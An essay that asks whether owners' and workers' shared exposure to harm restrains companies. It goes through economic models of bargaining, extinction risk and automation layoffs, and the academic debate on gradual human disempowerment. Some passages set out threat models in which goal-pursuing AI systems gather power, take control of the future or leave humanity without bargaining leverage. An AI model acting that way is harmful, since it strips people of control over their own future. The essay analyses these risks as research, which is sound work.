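# Shared fate as a limit on corporate harm, and what AI staff would change

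## The claim that human owners and staff limit corporate harm

A company can make money by harming people who have no say in what it does. Economists call this cost to outsiders an externality. For example, a mill might save money by emptying its waste into a river, making people in the town downstream sick. Laws, taxes and public anger prevent some of this harm. "Shared fate" may be a more basic restraint. It means that the people who own, run or staff an organization suffer part of the harm it does because they live in the world it harms. They breathe the same air as everyone else, live under the same governments and sell to the same public.

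If shared fate restrains companies, there should be some degree of harm, here called "the limit", beyond which the people in a company would stop the harm by choosing differently or refusing to go on. Where the limit lies matters more now that companies can use AI staff, meaning AI systems that do work, including management, that employees would otherwise do. A company with AI staff has fewer people inside it who could suffer from its harm or object to it.

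### Grace's corporation argument

The claim appeared in 2022 in a dispute about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, begins with the usual argument for catastrophe. On this argument, people will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals. Those goals will probably be very bad by human standards, because nobody knows how to specify good ones or how to give a system exactly the goal intended. Systems that clever will end up in control of the future, either by seizing power quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

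Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation" and found that most of the argument still applied. In this version, companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A simple goal such as maximum revenue can serve a company well for years, until it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly hurt society. A large company can also do things far beyond the ability of any one person, so we should expect it to accumulate power at everyone else's expense. By this reasoning, companies will probably take over the future and ruin it. Grace observed that people see real problems with companies but do not generally think they threaten human survival. She therefore thought the argument "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning also leads to a conclusion people have good grounds to reject.

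Instead, she described a familiar world in which powerful companies have goals that differ from human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are glad the companies exist. On this view, a misaligned company, one whose working goals conflict with what people in general want, is a common nuisance that other organized groups keep in check.

Grace listed three differences between companies and AI systems that someone might point to. Companies might lack the intelligence or the coherence, or it might matter that they are "made of humans so can be somewhat reined in". She did not defend or develop any of these. She argued that anyone who relies on one has to include it in the case for AI catastrophe and show that it holds for companies but not for AI.

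The reply about humans fills only a few words in her essay. Spelled out, it needs four steps.

1. A company can act only through people. Somebody has to approve the plan, carry it out and pay for it.
2. Those people live in the world that the company affects.
3. Harm of sufficient size therefore reaches them, or others they care about.
4. They see it coming, and enough of them are willing and able to stop it.

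The third step holds for harm on the scale of extinction but is doubtful for harm confined to one valley, where the owner may never go. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which requires insiders to know about the harm, believe in it, mind it more than losing their income, and have enough power to act. AI systems would fail the second step, at least in the ordinary sense of having lungs and children, which is the difference Grace asked for. This is also a problem for companies, since a company that replaces its employees with AI systems no longer fully meets the first two steps.

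### Stake and reliance

The phrase "made of humans" covers two mechanisms that are easy to confuse. The first is stake, or what a person stands to lose from an organization's harm, which gives them a motive to limit it. A plant manager whose children drink the town's water has a stake in where the waste goes. The second is reliance, or an organization's need for human work, money or consent, which lets people restrain it by withholding what it needs. The plant shuts if the crew walks out, the bank calls in its loans or nobody buys the product.

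A person can have a stake in what a company does without having leverage over it, and the reverse is also possible. A fisherman downstream has a large stake and no leverage, because the company does not need him for anything. A shipping clerk a thousand miles away drinks clean water, but the company needs somebody to do her job, and she may refuse to do it out of conscience or fear of the law. A remark elsewhere in Grace's essay bears on cases like the clerk's. Even quite evil people, she wrote, mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it is not in their interests. Other people's power to punish them or stop dealing with them restrains them when goodwill does not. She guessed that such incentives would restrain a narrower range of characters as the characters became more capable.

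The two mechanisms fail under different conditions. Stake fails when the harm is slow, uncertain or spread so thinly that an insider's share of it is smaller than his bonus. It also fails when insiders can protect themselves by buying a water filter or a house upwind. Reliance fails when the company can replace the people it relies on.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out the second kind of failure in a bargaining model. The two parties are humanity and the AI systems in use, and they divide one unit of resources. Let *h* be the share that people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the AI's independence: the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI with no concern for people gains only the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, from their cooperation, so it has no reason to give up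 more than that share to keep it. People may also be able to do damage if talks fail. Let γ be that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. People can then keep their old standard of living only if

*h* < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need 0.3 of the resources, will keep working for that much, and cannot damage the AI. At θ = 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 0.4 to keep them working, so an acceptable bargain is possible. At θ = 0.8, it would give up at most 0.2, so no acceptable bargain exists. The AI's raw capability does not affect 1 − θ, because doubling its output doubles both what it makes with people and what it makes without them. Capability does affect γ, because the same act of sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of a larger output.

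Even if people and an AI can strike a bargain, it may leave people worse off than before, because if the AI has most of the bargaining power, people get only what keeps them at work. Mohseni also found that when several identical groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if talks collapsed, however badly the other side needs the input. Leverage comes from controlling a chokepoint, which the groups could do by forming a coalition to supply the input jointly.

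This result applies to a company's employees with little change. One engineer's refusal to sign does not restrain the company if a replacement signs, but a refusal by the whole profession might. The model is less useful on timing. Mohseni assumes that AI's independence rises with its capability, and acknowledges that dependence need not end if new tasks for people keep appearing.

### Which people AI staff would remove

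Owners, managers, staff and customers have different things to lose. The table assumes that AI systems do every job in a company, including management, while people still own it and buy from it. "Emptied" means that no people would remain in that role to bear the loss, and "Left" means that people would still fill it.

| | Air and water | A working state | A market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Health, unless they live far away; left | Courts that protect their property; left | Buyers for the product and the shares; left |
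| Managers | Health; emptied | Safety, and the risk of prosecution; emptied | Salary and bonus; emptied |
| Staff | Health, often close to the plant; emptied | Safety and rights at work; emptied | Wages; emptied |
| Customers | Health; left | Protection from fraud and dangerous goods; left | Goods they can afford; left, but weaker if they have lost their wages |

Replacing human staff with AI would empty half the cells. A dismissed engineer still drinks the local water, so she still has a stake in its safety, but she no longer has the job that would have let her report a leak or refuse to hide it. The remaining people, such as shareholders and customers, are further from the daily work. They see only accounts or prices, and may learn of the harm years after on-site staff would have.

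AI systems need electricity, chips, cooling, and enough public order to protect the buildings that house them. These needs would give a company with AI staff a reason to keep the power grid running, but not to keep the air clean, except where dirty air damages machines.

Two further changes could remove more of the people involved. A set of companies could form a closed loop, trading only with each other and surviving without human customers. Software could also control a company or other legal entity with no person in charge, an arrangement called an algorithmic entity. Without these changes, much depends on the owners. Mohseni argues more generally that if AI remains an obedient tool, everyone else is bargaining with the people who control it, and everyone else's position depends on how much those people care about them.

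### Why reliance might set a floor

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn about the loss of human involvement and make the best case that it protects people. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human wants tolerably well for two reasons. First, people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems cannot run without human labour and thought, which ties them to human needs even where nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate the second reason because they have never seen a society that could run without human labour and thought.

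Kulveit and colleagues draw their evidence from history. Regimes that seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide all still relied on people, they write, which left people some influence and caused the regimes to collapse eventually if they failed to support basic needs. A dictator needs police and soldiers, so he cannot do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, and he has to consider that units may refuse an order. This limit is weaker where a state needs its people less. "Rentier states", which live on oil revenue or other outside income rather than taxes, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern in ideas, since a creed that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

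The danger they infer does not require machines to rebel. If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, the tie weakens even when each system does what its operators ask. Companies and governments need only follow the incentives they already have, and a company that grows rich from automation can spend some of the money promoting laws and opinions that favour more automation.

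Kulveit and colleagues make the point about refusal mainly for states, but an accountant or a process engineer can refuse as well as a policeman can. The argument therefore supports a limit on companies too, but only on extreme harm. A regime that commits genocide and later collapses was stopped too late to save its victims, who were mostly people whose work and consent it was prepared to lose. Reliance protects the people an organization relies on, and a company may rely on very few of those it harms. The rentier states are more useful evidence because they differ from other states in how much they need their citizens, but they also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

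Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this picture leaves out conflict. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as counting the feedback that speeds people's loss of leverage but ignoring the feedback that would slow it, as though people would do nothing in response. His precedents are the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. His current examples include strikes and collective bargaining over AI in the creative industries. He adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

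I would not rely heavily on the precedents, since Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he also expects a rival bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies. His objection does show that timing matters, because a strike works while the company still needs the strikers. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, a promise about future terms is most likely to hold if people extract it while they still have leverage.

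### Why shared fate might be secondary

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, gave Grace a different answer. They worry less about companies than about AI mainly because a company has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It has relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and lose a lot to poor coordination. They expect AI systems to keep gaining capability until those systems could overpower everyone. In an aside, they allow that competition between companies could also end very badly in the long run, but say this would happen far more slowly than AI is advancing.

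If limited size and internal disorder keep companies from ruining the world, shared fate does little to prevent the most extreme harm, because even a company full of people who would gladly ruin the world would fail. Size and disorder explain less about ordinary harm, since a company can poison a valley without being more powerful than the rest of humanity. Shared fate, if it works, affects what people choose to do within those limits.

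AI staff could also lift the limit that poor coordination places on corporate harm. Much of that poor coordination comes from having human employees, who want different things and misunderstand each other. Copies of one AI system might have fewer of these problems, though smooth cooperation between them isn't guaranteed. A company that became more harmful after automating would therefore fit both accounts, since it might have lost the people who minded the harm or simply become better at getting things done.

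Other critics doubt that insiders restrain companies much even at ordinary scale. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that executives and directors try to hold the company back but often fail, because stock options reward them for the same thing that the company pursues. Managers paid this way still have a stake in clean water, but they also have a second, usually larger stake that conflicts with it.

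*Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* (2025), a blog post, argues that automation is already weakening the usual limits on a company (internal friction, dependence on society, slowness). Its example is the trading bot, which has no dissenting colleagues, doesn't need satisfied customers and can take part in a crash that destroys billions within minutes. The example is narrower than the conclusion, because a trading bot still belongs to a firm with owners and a regulator, and somebody has to take the other side of its trades. It does show that one department can lose its human staff while the rest of the company keeps its own.

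### What would count as evidence

No company has destroyed humanity, but every account above predicts this, so it isn't evidence for one account over another. The informative cases are smaller ones in which a company could do serious harm and the people inside it would be harmed too.

Shared fate is a strong limit on corporate harm if companies regularly stop once the harm would reach their own people, well before disaster and even when that means giving up significant profit. If so, firms whose leaders live near their own pollution would pollute far less than similar firms whose leaders live elsewhere. Case histories would include insiders who stopped the harm because they saw the danger to their families. In laboratory experiments, groups facing a shared loss would mostly avert it, and people would refuse harmful orders that AI systems carry out.

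A weak limit would affect the same comparisons in the same direction, but less strongly. Exposure would reduce the harm, delay it or move it to another town. Employees would object, and the company would replace them or wait for them to give up. The harm would often end only when a court intervened or the company collapsed, as with the regimes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI staff removed a weak limit, everyday harm might change only a little, but the loss could still matter a good deal for extreme harm, where there are no cases to study.

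Shared fate does not meaningfully limit corporate harm if owners' and staff's exposure to the harm makes no difference to how much their company does, after allowing for law, profit and size, if insiders knowingly poison their own households about as readily as they poison strangers, and if AI staff behave no worse than the people they replace. Jenner and Treutlein's explanation would then have to account for humanity's survival alone.

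Law complicates all of these comparisons, because a manager who cleans up for fear of prison is responding to a state penalty and might do the same if he lived far from the harm. Automating a company would also remove the restraint that comes from employees who refuse but leave the restraint that comes from owners, so it matters which group a finding concerns. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how fast the restraint from employees is disappearing by measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision.

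## What a personal stake can and cannot deter in theory

A stake gives a person a selfish reason to stop a harmful project only if they would lose more from the harm than they would gain from the project. Suppose a woman owns 10% of a firm that could take on a project worth $100m in extra profit, but the project would do $1bn of damage to the 10 million people in the region, including her. Her share of the profit would be $10m, and if the damage fell evenly on everyone, her share of it would be $100.

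Let *s* be her share of the firm, Π the extra profit, *H* the total harm and *N* the number of people who bear it. Leaving aside law and conscience, she will want the project whenever

*s* × Π > *H* / *N*

The same $1bn of damage would deter her if it fell on fewer than 100 people, because each would then lose more than $10m. Spread over 10 million people, the damage would have to reach $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, before her share cancelled her gain. Even if she lived beside the plant and suffered a hundred times as much as the average resident, $1bn of damage spread that widely would cost her only $10,000. A plant manager next door who stood to earn a $5,000 bonus from the project would have a selfish reason to oppose it. Living close to the harm should therefore restrain people with modest gains much more than it restrains large owners. O'Reilly's complaint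 about stock options fits the formula too, since options increase executives' gains without increasing their share of the damage.

Owners with smaller shareholdings are easier to deter. Someone with a millionth of the firm would gain $100 and lose $100, and anyone with less would lose more than they gained. If the 10 million residents owned the firm in equal shares, each would gain $10 and lose $100, and they would vote the project down.

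### Investors who own a slice of everything

Few firms are owned by the people they harm, but some investors own shares in almost every large company, including those that other companies' pollution damages. IEEFA (2024), a research institute that studies energy finance, describes these "universal owners" as holding a small but representative slice of the global economy. A universal owner cannot escape economy-wide damage by selling one company's shares, so it has a financial reason to push the polluters in its portfolio to stop. Many of these investors are index funds, which buy the whole market instead of picking stocks. ProMarket (2022) cites estimates that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are together the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies.

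Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, considered what would happen if BlackRock forced ExxonMobil and Chevron each to cut emissions by 40%, and their share prices fell by 20% as a result. BlackRock would lose $6.3bn on its holdings in the two companies. To estimate the benefit, Condon ran a standard economic model of climate change with and without the removal of 1% of industrial emissions each year until 2100, then added up the difference in damage over 100 years, discounted at 7% a year. BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7bn of damage, leaving it $3.4bn better off, even though the two oil companies' shareholders would lose.

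Condon calls this an oversimplification because it leaves out how supply and demand would respond. If other producers replaced a little over a third of the emissions that ExxonMobil and Chevron cut, the avoided damage would drop below $6.3bn and BlackRock would lose money. Kahan and Rock (2023) raise the same problem more generally in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, where they argue that competitors' responses could leave universal owners with the losses and none of the gains. They add that corporate law treats each firm separately, so directors who sacrificed their own company to benefit a shareholder's other holdings would have difficulty justifying this legally.

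Condon also offers evidence that investors already act this way. By 2019, 360 institutional investors controlling $34 trillion had pledged to press companies on climate. Index funds were among the most vocal in demanding that companies disclose climate risks, which is odd because they hold a stock whatever its prospects. Shareholders with concentrated holdings seemed less supportive. But fund managers may have been giving their clients what they asked for, and pledges and disclosure cost an oil company much less than cutting emissions by 40%.

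The most detailed case against relying on universal owners comes from Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*. He makes three objections:

- **Index funds cannot reach most polluters.** Many are private companies or have a dominant shareholder who can ignore the funds. Tallarita examined 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies whose insiders held more than 20% of the shares made up 94% of the group.
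- **Index funds feel only part of the harm.** They lose when large companies lose, but they don't bear the costs that fall on consumers or small firms. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but supply only 8% of the revenue of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.
- **A fund manager runs many funds with different interests.** A cut in oil output that helps a fund holding the whole market hurts an energy fund run by the same firm, and the manager owes a duty to the investors in both.

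Tallarita's second objection also concerns how future damage is discounted. Most experts would discount future climate damage by 1–3% a year, while the stock market discounts at 7% or more. $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $37 today at 2%, but only about $3 at 7%. This gap doesn't overturn Condon's figure, which already uses 7%, but it means a universal owner could do everything in its own interest and still leave most of the harm in place.

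In *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, Gosling (2024) finds problems with the ideas that investors' portfolios as a whole would benefit financially from limiting warming to 1.5°C and that investors could bring it about. Investors who try also face a legal risk. Texas has led an antitrust case against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard that centres on coal. *Texas vs BlackRock Could Have Implications Beyond ESG*, in Institutional Investor, reports an academic argument that the case puts the theory of common ownership before a judge for the first time.

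Replacing staff with AI would leave shareholders in place, so universal owners, who hold shares across the whole market, could still restrain companies. I think Tallarita is right that this restraint is real but small. It depends on harm to people also harming large companies, and would disappear if those companies traded only with one another.

### Gambling with one's own life

Harm that kills is different, because an owner cannot bear a ten-millionth of her own death. Suppose a project carries a probability *p* of killing everyone, the owner included. Let *V* be the money value she puts on her own life and *G* her gain from the project. She accepts the gamble while

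*p* × *V* < *G*

If *V* is $50m and *G* is $10m, she accepts any risk below 20%. A selfish person with no stake would accept even a 100% risk, so the stake deters her from the worst gambles. But it permits far more risk than other people would want. If the world's 8 billion people valued their lives at only $1m each, a project worth $100m in total would not be worth the risk to them if that risk exceeded about one in 80 million.

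Economists estimate *V* from the extra pay that people demand for taking small risks. Someone who wants an extra $1,000 to face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death has a *V* of $10m, which is about the usual figure for a 40-year-old American. The formula becomes unreliable at high risks, because hardly anybody would accept certain death for $10m. It also values every dollar equally, although another $10m benefits a rich owner less than a poor one. Both corrections lower the real cut-off below 20%, which makes the stake a stronger deterrent.

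Other corrections weaken it. Perhaps a rival will run the same gamble if she refuses. Let *r* be the fraction of the risk that her refusal would remove. She now has a selfish reason to refuse only if

*r* × *p* × *V* > *G*

If refusing removes a tenth of the risk, then even when *p* is 100% she gives up $10m to save only a tenth of $50m, or $5m, so no level of risk deters her. With these figures, refusing can be worthwhile only if it removes more than a fifth of the risk. Ten such owners might each go ahead with a project that all ten would gladly ban. If she thinks her rivals are more careless than she is, *r* may even be negative, and her fear of death becomes a reason to finish the project before they do. This reasoning has an obvious appeal for companies racing to build AI.

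Delay also weakens the limit. Suppose the danger is 20 years away and the owner, in her late sixties, has an even chance of living that long. If she discounts the future at 3% a year, her $50m life counts for about $14m in the decision, and she accepts risks up to 72%. At 7% a year, it counts for $6.5m, which is less than her gain, so again no risk deters her. She would also have fewer years left to lose by then. Love for her grandchildren would make her more cautious, whereas a young owner who expects to be alive in 20 years has a direct reason to care.

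Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He found, to his surprise, that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. He also concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, since safer methods could persuade such people to go ahead.

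### Jones on growth and extinction

The owner in these examples keeps a tenth of the profit and leaves nearly all of the danger to others. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, considers what happens when everyone shares the gains as evenly as the danger. Jones imagines a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally. AI raises growth in consumption per person to *g* = 10% a year, against the usual 2% in the United States, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of human extinction. The planner has to choose how many years to use AI.

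Population size does not affect the planner's choice, because each additional person both benefits from growth and risks death. The planner therefore chooses what a typical selfish individual would choose. This makes the model a useful test of shared fate in the best case, where no owner takes more than her share.

The planner should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth *g*/δ years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of their life is worth about $250,000, or about 6 years of consumption today. If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

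How long this takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists write as γ. When γ is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the planner stops, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and the value of life rises much faster with wealth. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is 5, and the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration, so the sensitivity of the results matters more than the exact numbers.

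In his second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when people first use the AI. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept for different benefits. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
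|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, people would accept very little extra risk in exchange for unlimited consumption, because their utility is already fairly close to its upper limit. This is the best theoretical case I know of that a personal stake restrains rich people. Jones notes that the rich should be less willing to gamble than the poor. In his formula with γ at 2, the largest risk a person would accept for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% for the average American to about 0.7% for someone who consumes ten times as much. An owner that rich would turn down gambles that she would take under the simpler formula, which puts a fixed price on a life.

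The result reverses when γ is near 1, though Jones finds the results in that range unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes a higher value. The prospect of longer life raises the acceptable risk sharply at every γ, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra dollars do. If the planner also gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption with longer lives exceeds 90%.

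One reply to Jones is that his model leaves out the choice to wait, though he acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can. In a commentary titled *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. He later corrected an error in his code that had hidden some of the best answers. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases where it was not in the original.

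### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, has since set out the case for accepting a substantial risk of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, an approach he calls "person-affecting".

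He first compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the cut-off is 33%.

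Old age raises this cut-off. A person with ten years left who hopes to gain 20 more should accept a risk of up to 67%. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, because they have less to lose and are less able to wait. A person's own mortality, which already made *V* smaller, can therefore also make *G* larger. An ageing founder who expects AI to cure ageing has a survival motive both for launching and for holding back.

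Bostrom then allows the risk to fall over time as safety work advances. Waiting makes the eventual launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years from 50%. Discounting the future generally lengthens the wait, though the prospect of a much better life after the launch can reverse that effect. Since researchers should learn fastest once they have the finished system, he favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for perhaps months or a few years before releasing it fully.

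A company might not pause for that long even if its leaders agreed with every step. Bostrom thinks a developer with a lead over its rivals could use it to take extra precautions, but says current leads are a few months. He also notes that some people have private reasons to hurry, such as profit or glory, which his averages leave out.

Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores future generations and never discusses whether people consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. He also doubts that the models describe what people want. He thinks that if most people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a shot at living to 1,000, they would reject even 1% and find the question absurd.

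The last objection matters most for predicting behaviour. A selfish founder may ignore both future generations and the need for consent. But if Häggström is right about ordinary preferences, people fear a shared death much more than these models assume, so a personal stake deters them more than the models predict. He offers this as a guess, without survey evidence. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and the recommended waits are somewhat longer in the version of his model that allows for this.

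Both Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. The two are equivalent for a selfish individual, who faces a 10% chance of death either way, but most people would see a large moral difference, as Jones acknowledges. Under that equivalence, a 97% cut-off would justify killing 97% of people now so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and I read the cut-offs as describing how much a purely selfish person might risk.

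### Staff with no life to lose

Owners usually stand to gain much more than employees, so their cut-offs are higher. An engineer who values her life at $10m and expects a $50,000 bonus should refuse to work on anything with more than a 0.5% chance of killing her. If refusing would also cost her $450,000 in lost pay, the cut-off rises to 5%, still well below the owner's 20%. By this measure, staff should object to a deadly project at a much lower level of risk than its owners would.

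Whether an employee's objection does any good depends on *r*, the fraction of the risk that refusing would remove. As with Mohseni's interchangeable suppliers, *r* is close to zero for an engineer whom the company can easily replace, so she has little reason to turn down the bonus. It may be large where one leaked document could stop the project.

AI staff would have no life to lose, so *V* is zero. The condition *p* × *V* < *G* then holds for any positive gain, even if everyone else is certain to die. An AI system may have nothing to gain either, in which case self-interest gives it no reason to go ahead or to stop. Its conduct then depends on the values it picked up in training, the orders it receives and the law. The law can only work through people, since nobody can jail software. An owner who fears a fine or prison can order the AI to stop, but the decision then rests with the person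 whose cut-off was already the highest.

An AI system's values could more than make up for its lack of a personal stake. Suppose an owner with a *V* of $50m also cares very slightly about strangers, so that she would give up $1 to save a stranger's life. Saving all 8 billion people would then be worth $8bn to her, about 160 times as much as her own survival. Her cut-off for a $10m gain drops from 20% to about 0.12%. An AI system with the same concern for strangers and no personal stake would have almost the same cut-off.

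Few people feel 8 billion deaths as 8 billion times worse than one, so ordinary decency restrains them less than the size of the harm would suggest. An AI system might respond more consistently to the number of deaths if its developers trained it to. But a company that wanted obedient staff could train that concern out or buy a system without it, whereas an engineer fears for her own life whether or not her employer approves.

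## Whether companies need human customers

If AI systems did all of a company's work, it would still have customers, who seem to give it a reason to protect people that doesn't depend on conscience or fear of death. A company that killed or bankrupted its buyers would ruin itself. If profit requires living people with money to spend, even a company with no people in it would have to stop well short of destroying humanity.

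This restraint is weak for a single company. Tobacco firms have profited for generations from a product that kills many of its buyers, because the deaths come late and new smokers replace the dead. Even a sudden death costs a company only its own share of what the customer would have spent. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year, $600 of it on products from a firm whose chemicals eventually kill the family. The firm loses $600 a year in sales, while everyone else the family paid loses the other $59,400. Companies as a whole lose the full $60,000, so they have more reason to keep the family alive, unless they can replace its spending with sales to one another.

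### What people's spending supports today

Companies currently depend heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP. Pay for labour is around 60% of GDP and has stayed close to that for over a century. Spending and pay help sustain each other. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and she has the money for it mainly because she is paid for her own work.

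If pay is 60% of GDP and consumer spending is 70%, at least a seventh of consumer spending must come from other sources, such as pensions, dividends, benefits and borrowing. Companies need customers with money, whether or not it comes from a job, and they already sell a good deal to people who do no work.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to cut the link between work and income, for reasons that go beyond wages. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules when they hire people, but they face few equivalent costs for software. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave firms with fewer skilled people to hire and a stronger reason to automate.

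The effect on people then depends on whether they lose power in absolute terms or only relative to AI systems. In the milder case, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through shares, benefits or a basic income while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy. Suppose the economy grows 100-fold while people's combined income doubles. Everyone could live better than before, but people would receive only 2% of all income. A company in that economy could lose every human customer and still keep nearly all its revenue.

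In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. If robot factories and data centres wanted the same land as farmers, and rents rose tenfold while incomes doubled, people could afford a fifth as much farmland as before. This could happen without anyone intending it, if landowners accepted the highest bids and the companies bidding did not need the crops.

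### Why each company can afford to lose shared customers

Long before then, companies might notice that layoffs were draining their own sales, and stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model to find out when they would. It contains *n* identical firms that sell to the same public. A worker costs *w* a year, and AI can do the same job for *c*. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the firms' products. After a layoff, a new job or benefits replace a fraction η of the lost pay. Each layoff therefore removes

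*d* = λ × (1 − η) × *w*

from the firms' combined sales. Because the firms share sales equally, the one that dismissed the worker loses only *d*/*n*, but it keeps the whole saving, *w* − *c*. If every job is equally easy to automate, each firm replaces all its staff, and every firm ends up poorer, whenever

*d*/*n* < *w* − *c* < *d*

Suppose ten firms employ 100 workers each. Each worker earns $50,000 a year and AI to replace them costs $20,000, so a layoff saves $30,000. Workers spend 90% of their income with these ten firms, and new jobs and benefits replace 20% of lost pay, so each layoff removes $36,000 of sales. The firm that makes the layoff bears a tenth of this loss, $3,600, and comes out $26,400 ahead. Its nine rivals lose $32,400 between them. The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes, compared with a world in which nobody automates.

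| | The other nine keep their staff | The other nine replace their staff |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | No change | −$3.24m |
| This firm replaces its staff | +$2.64m | −$0.6m |

The firm does better by replacing its staff whatever the others do, so all ten replace their staff and each loses $600,000 a year. Better forecasting would not help, because every firm in the model already foresees exactly what will happen. An agreement would help only if all ten kept to it, and each would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals could not easily check how much a firm had automated. A single company that owned the whole market would bear the full $36,000 and keep its workers. An investor who controlled all ten firms would also keep the workers. This gives the universal owners in Condon's argument another reason to restrain their companies, if they can influence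 them.

More competition therefore makes the trap worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. Better AI can also make it worse. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, when AI produces more per task than a person, each firm automates further to take sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out once every firm does the same. They acknowledge that prices would fall as output rose, and they do not claim that more productive AI makes people worse off overall.

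They conclude that only a tax on each automated job would fully correct the incentive. In the example, the tax would equal the $32,400 harm that a layoff does to rival firms, turning the $26,400 gain into a $6,000 loss. A basic income would not slow automation, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm dismisses anyone. But it would keep customers solvent, which matters more to whether companies run out of buyers. Every company would benefit from the extra spending but would prefer that somebody else paid for it.

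The cheaper AI is, the less reason owners have to keep ordinary customers in work. With the figures above, firms fall into the trap, where they reduce their own profits by automating, only while AI costs between $14,000 and $46,400 per job. If the cost drops to $10,000, each layoff saves $40,000 and removes $36,000 of sales, so the owners as a group gain by dismissing everybody, and even a monopolist would do it. The workers still lose their pay. In the paper's own illustrative figures, AI costs 30% of the wage and each layoff removes sales worth 35% of it, so owners again gain from a good deal of automation. Profits suffer there because firms automate too much. When some jobs are harder to automate than others, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively.

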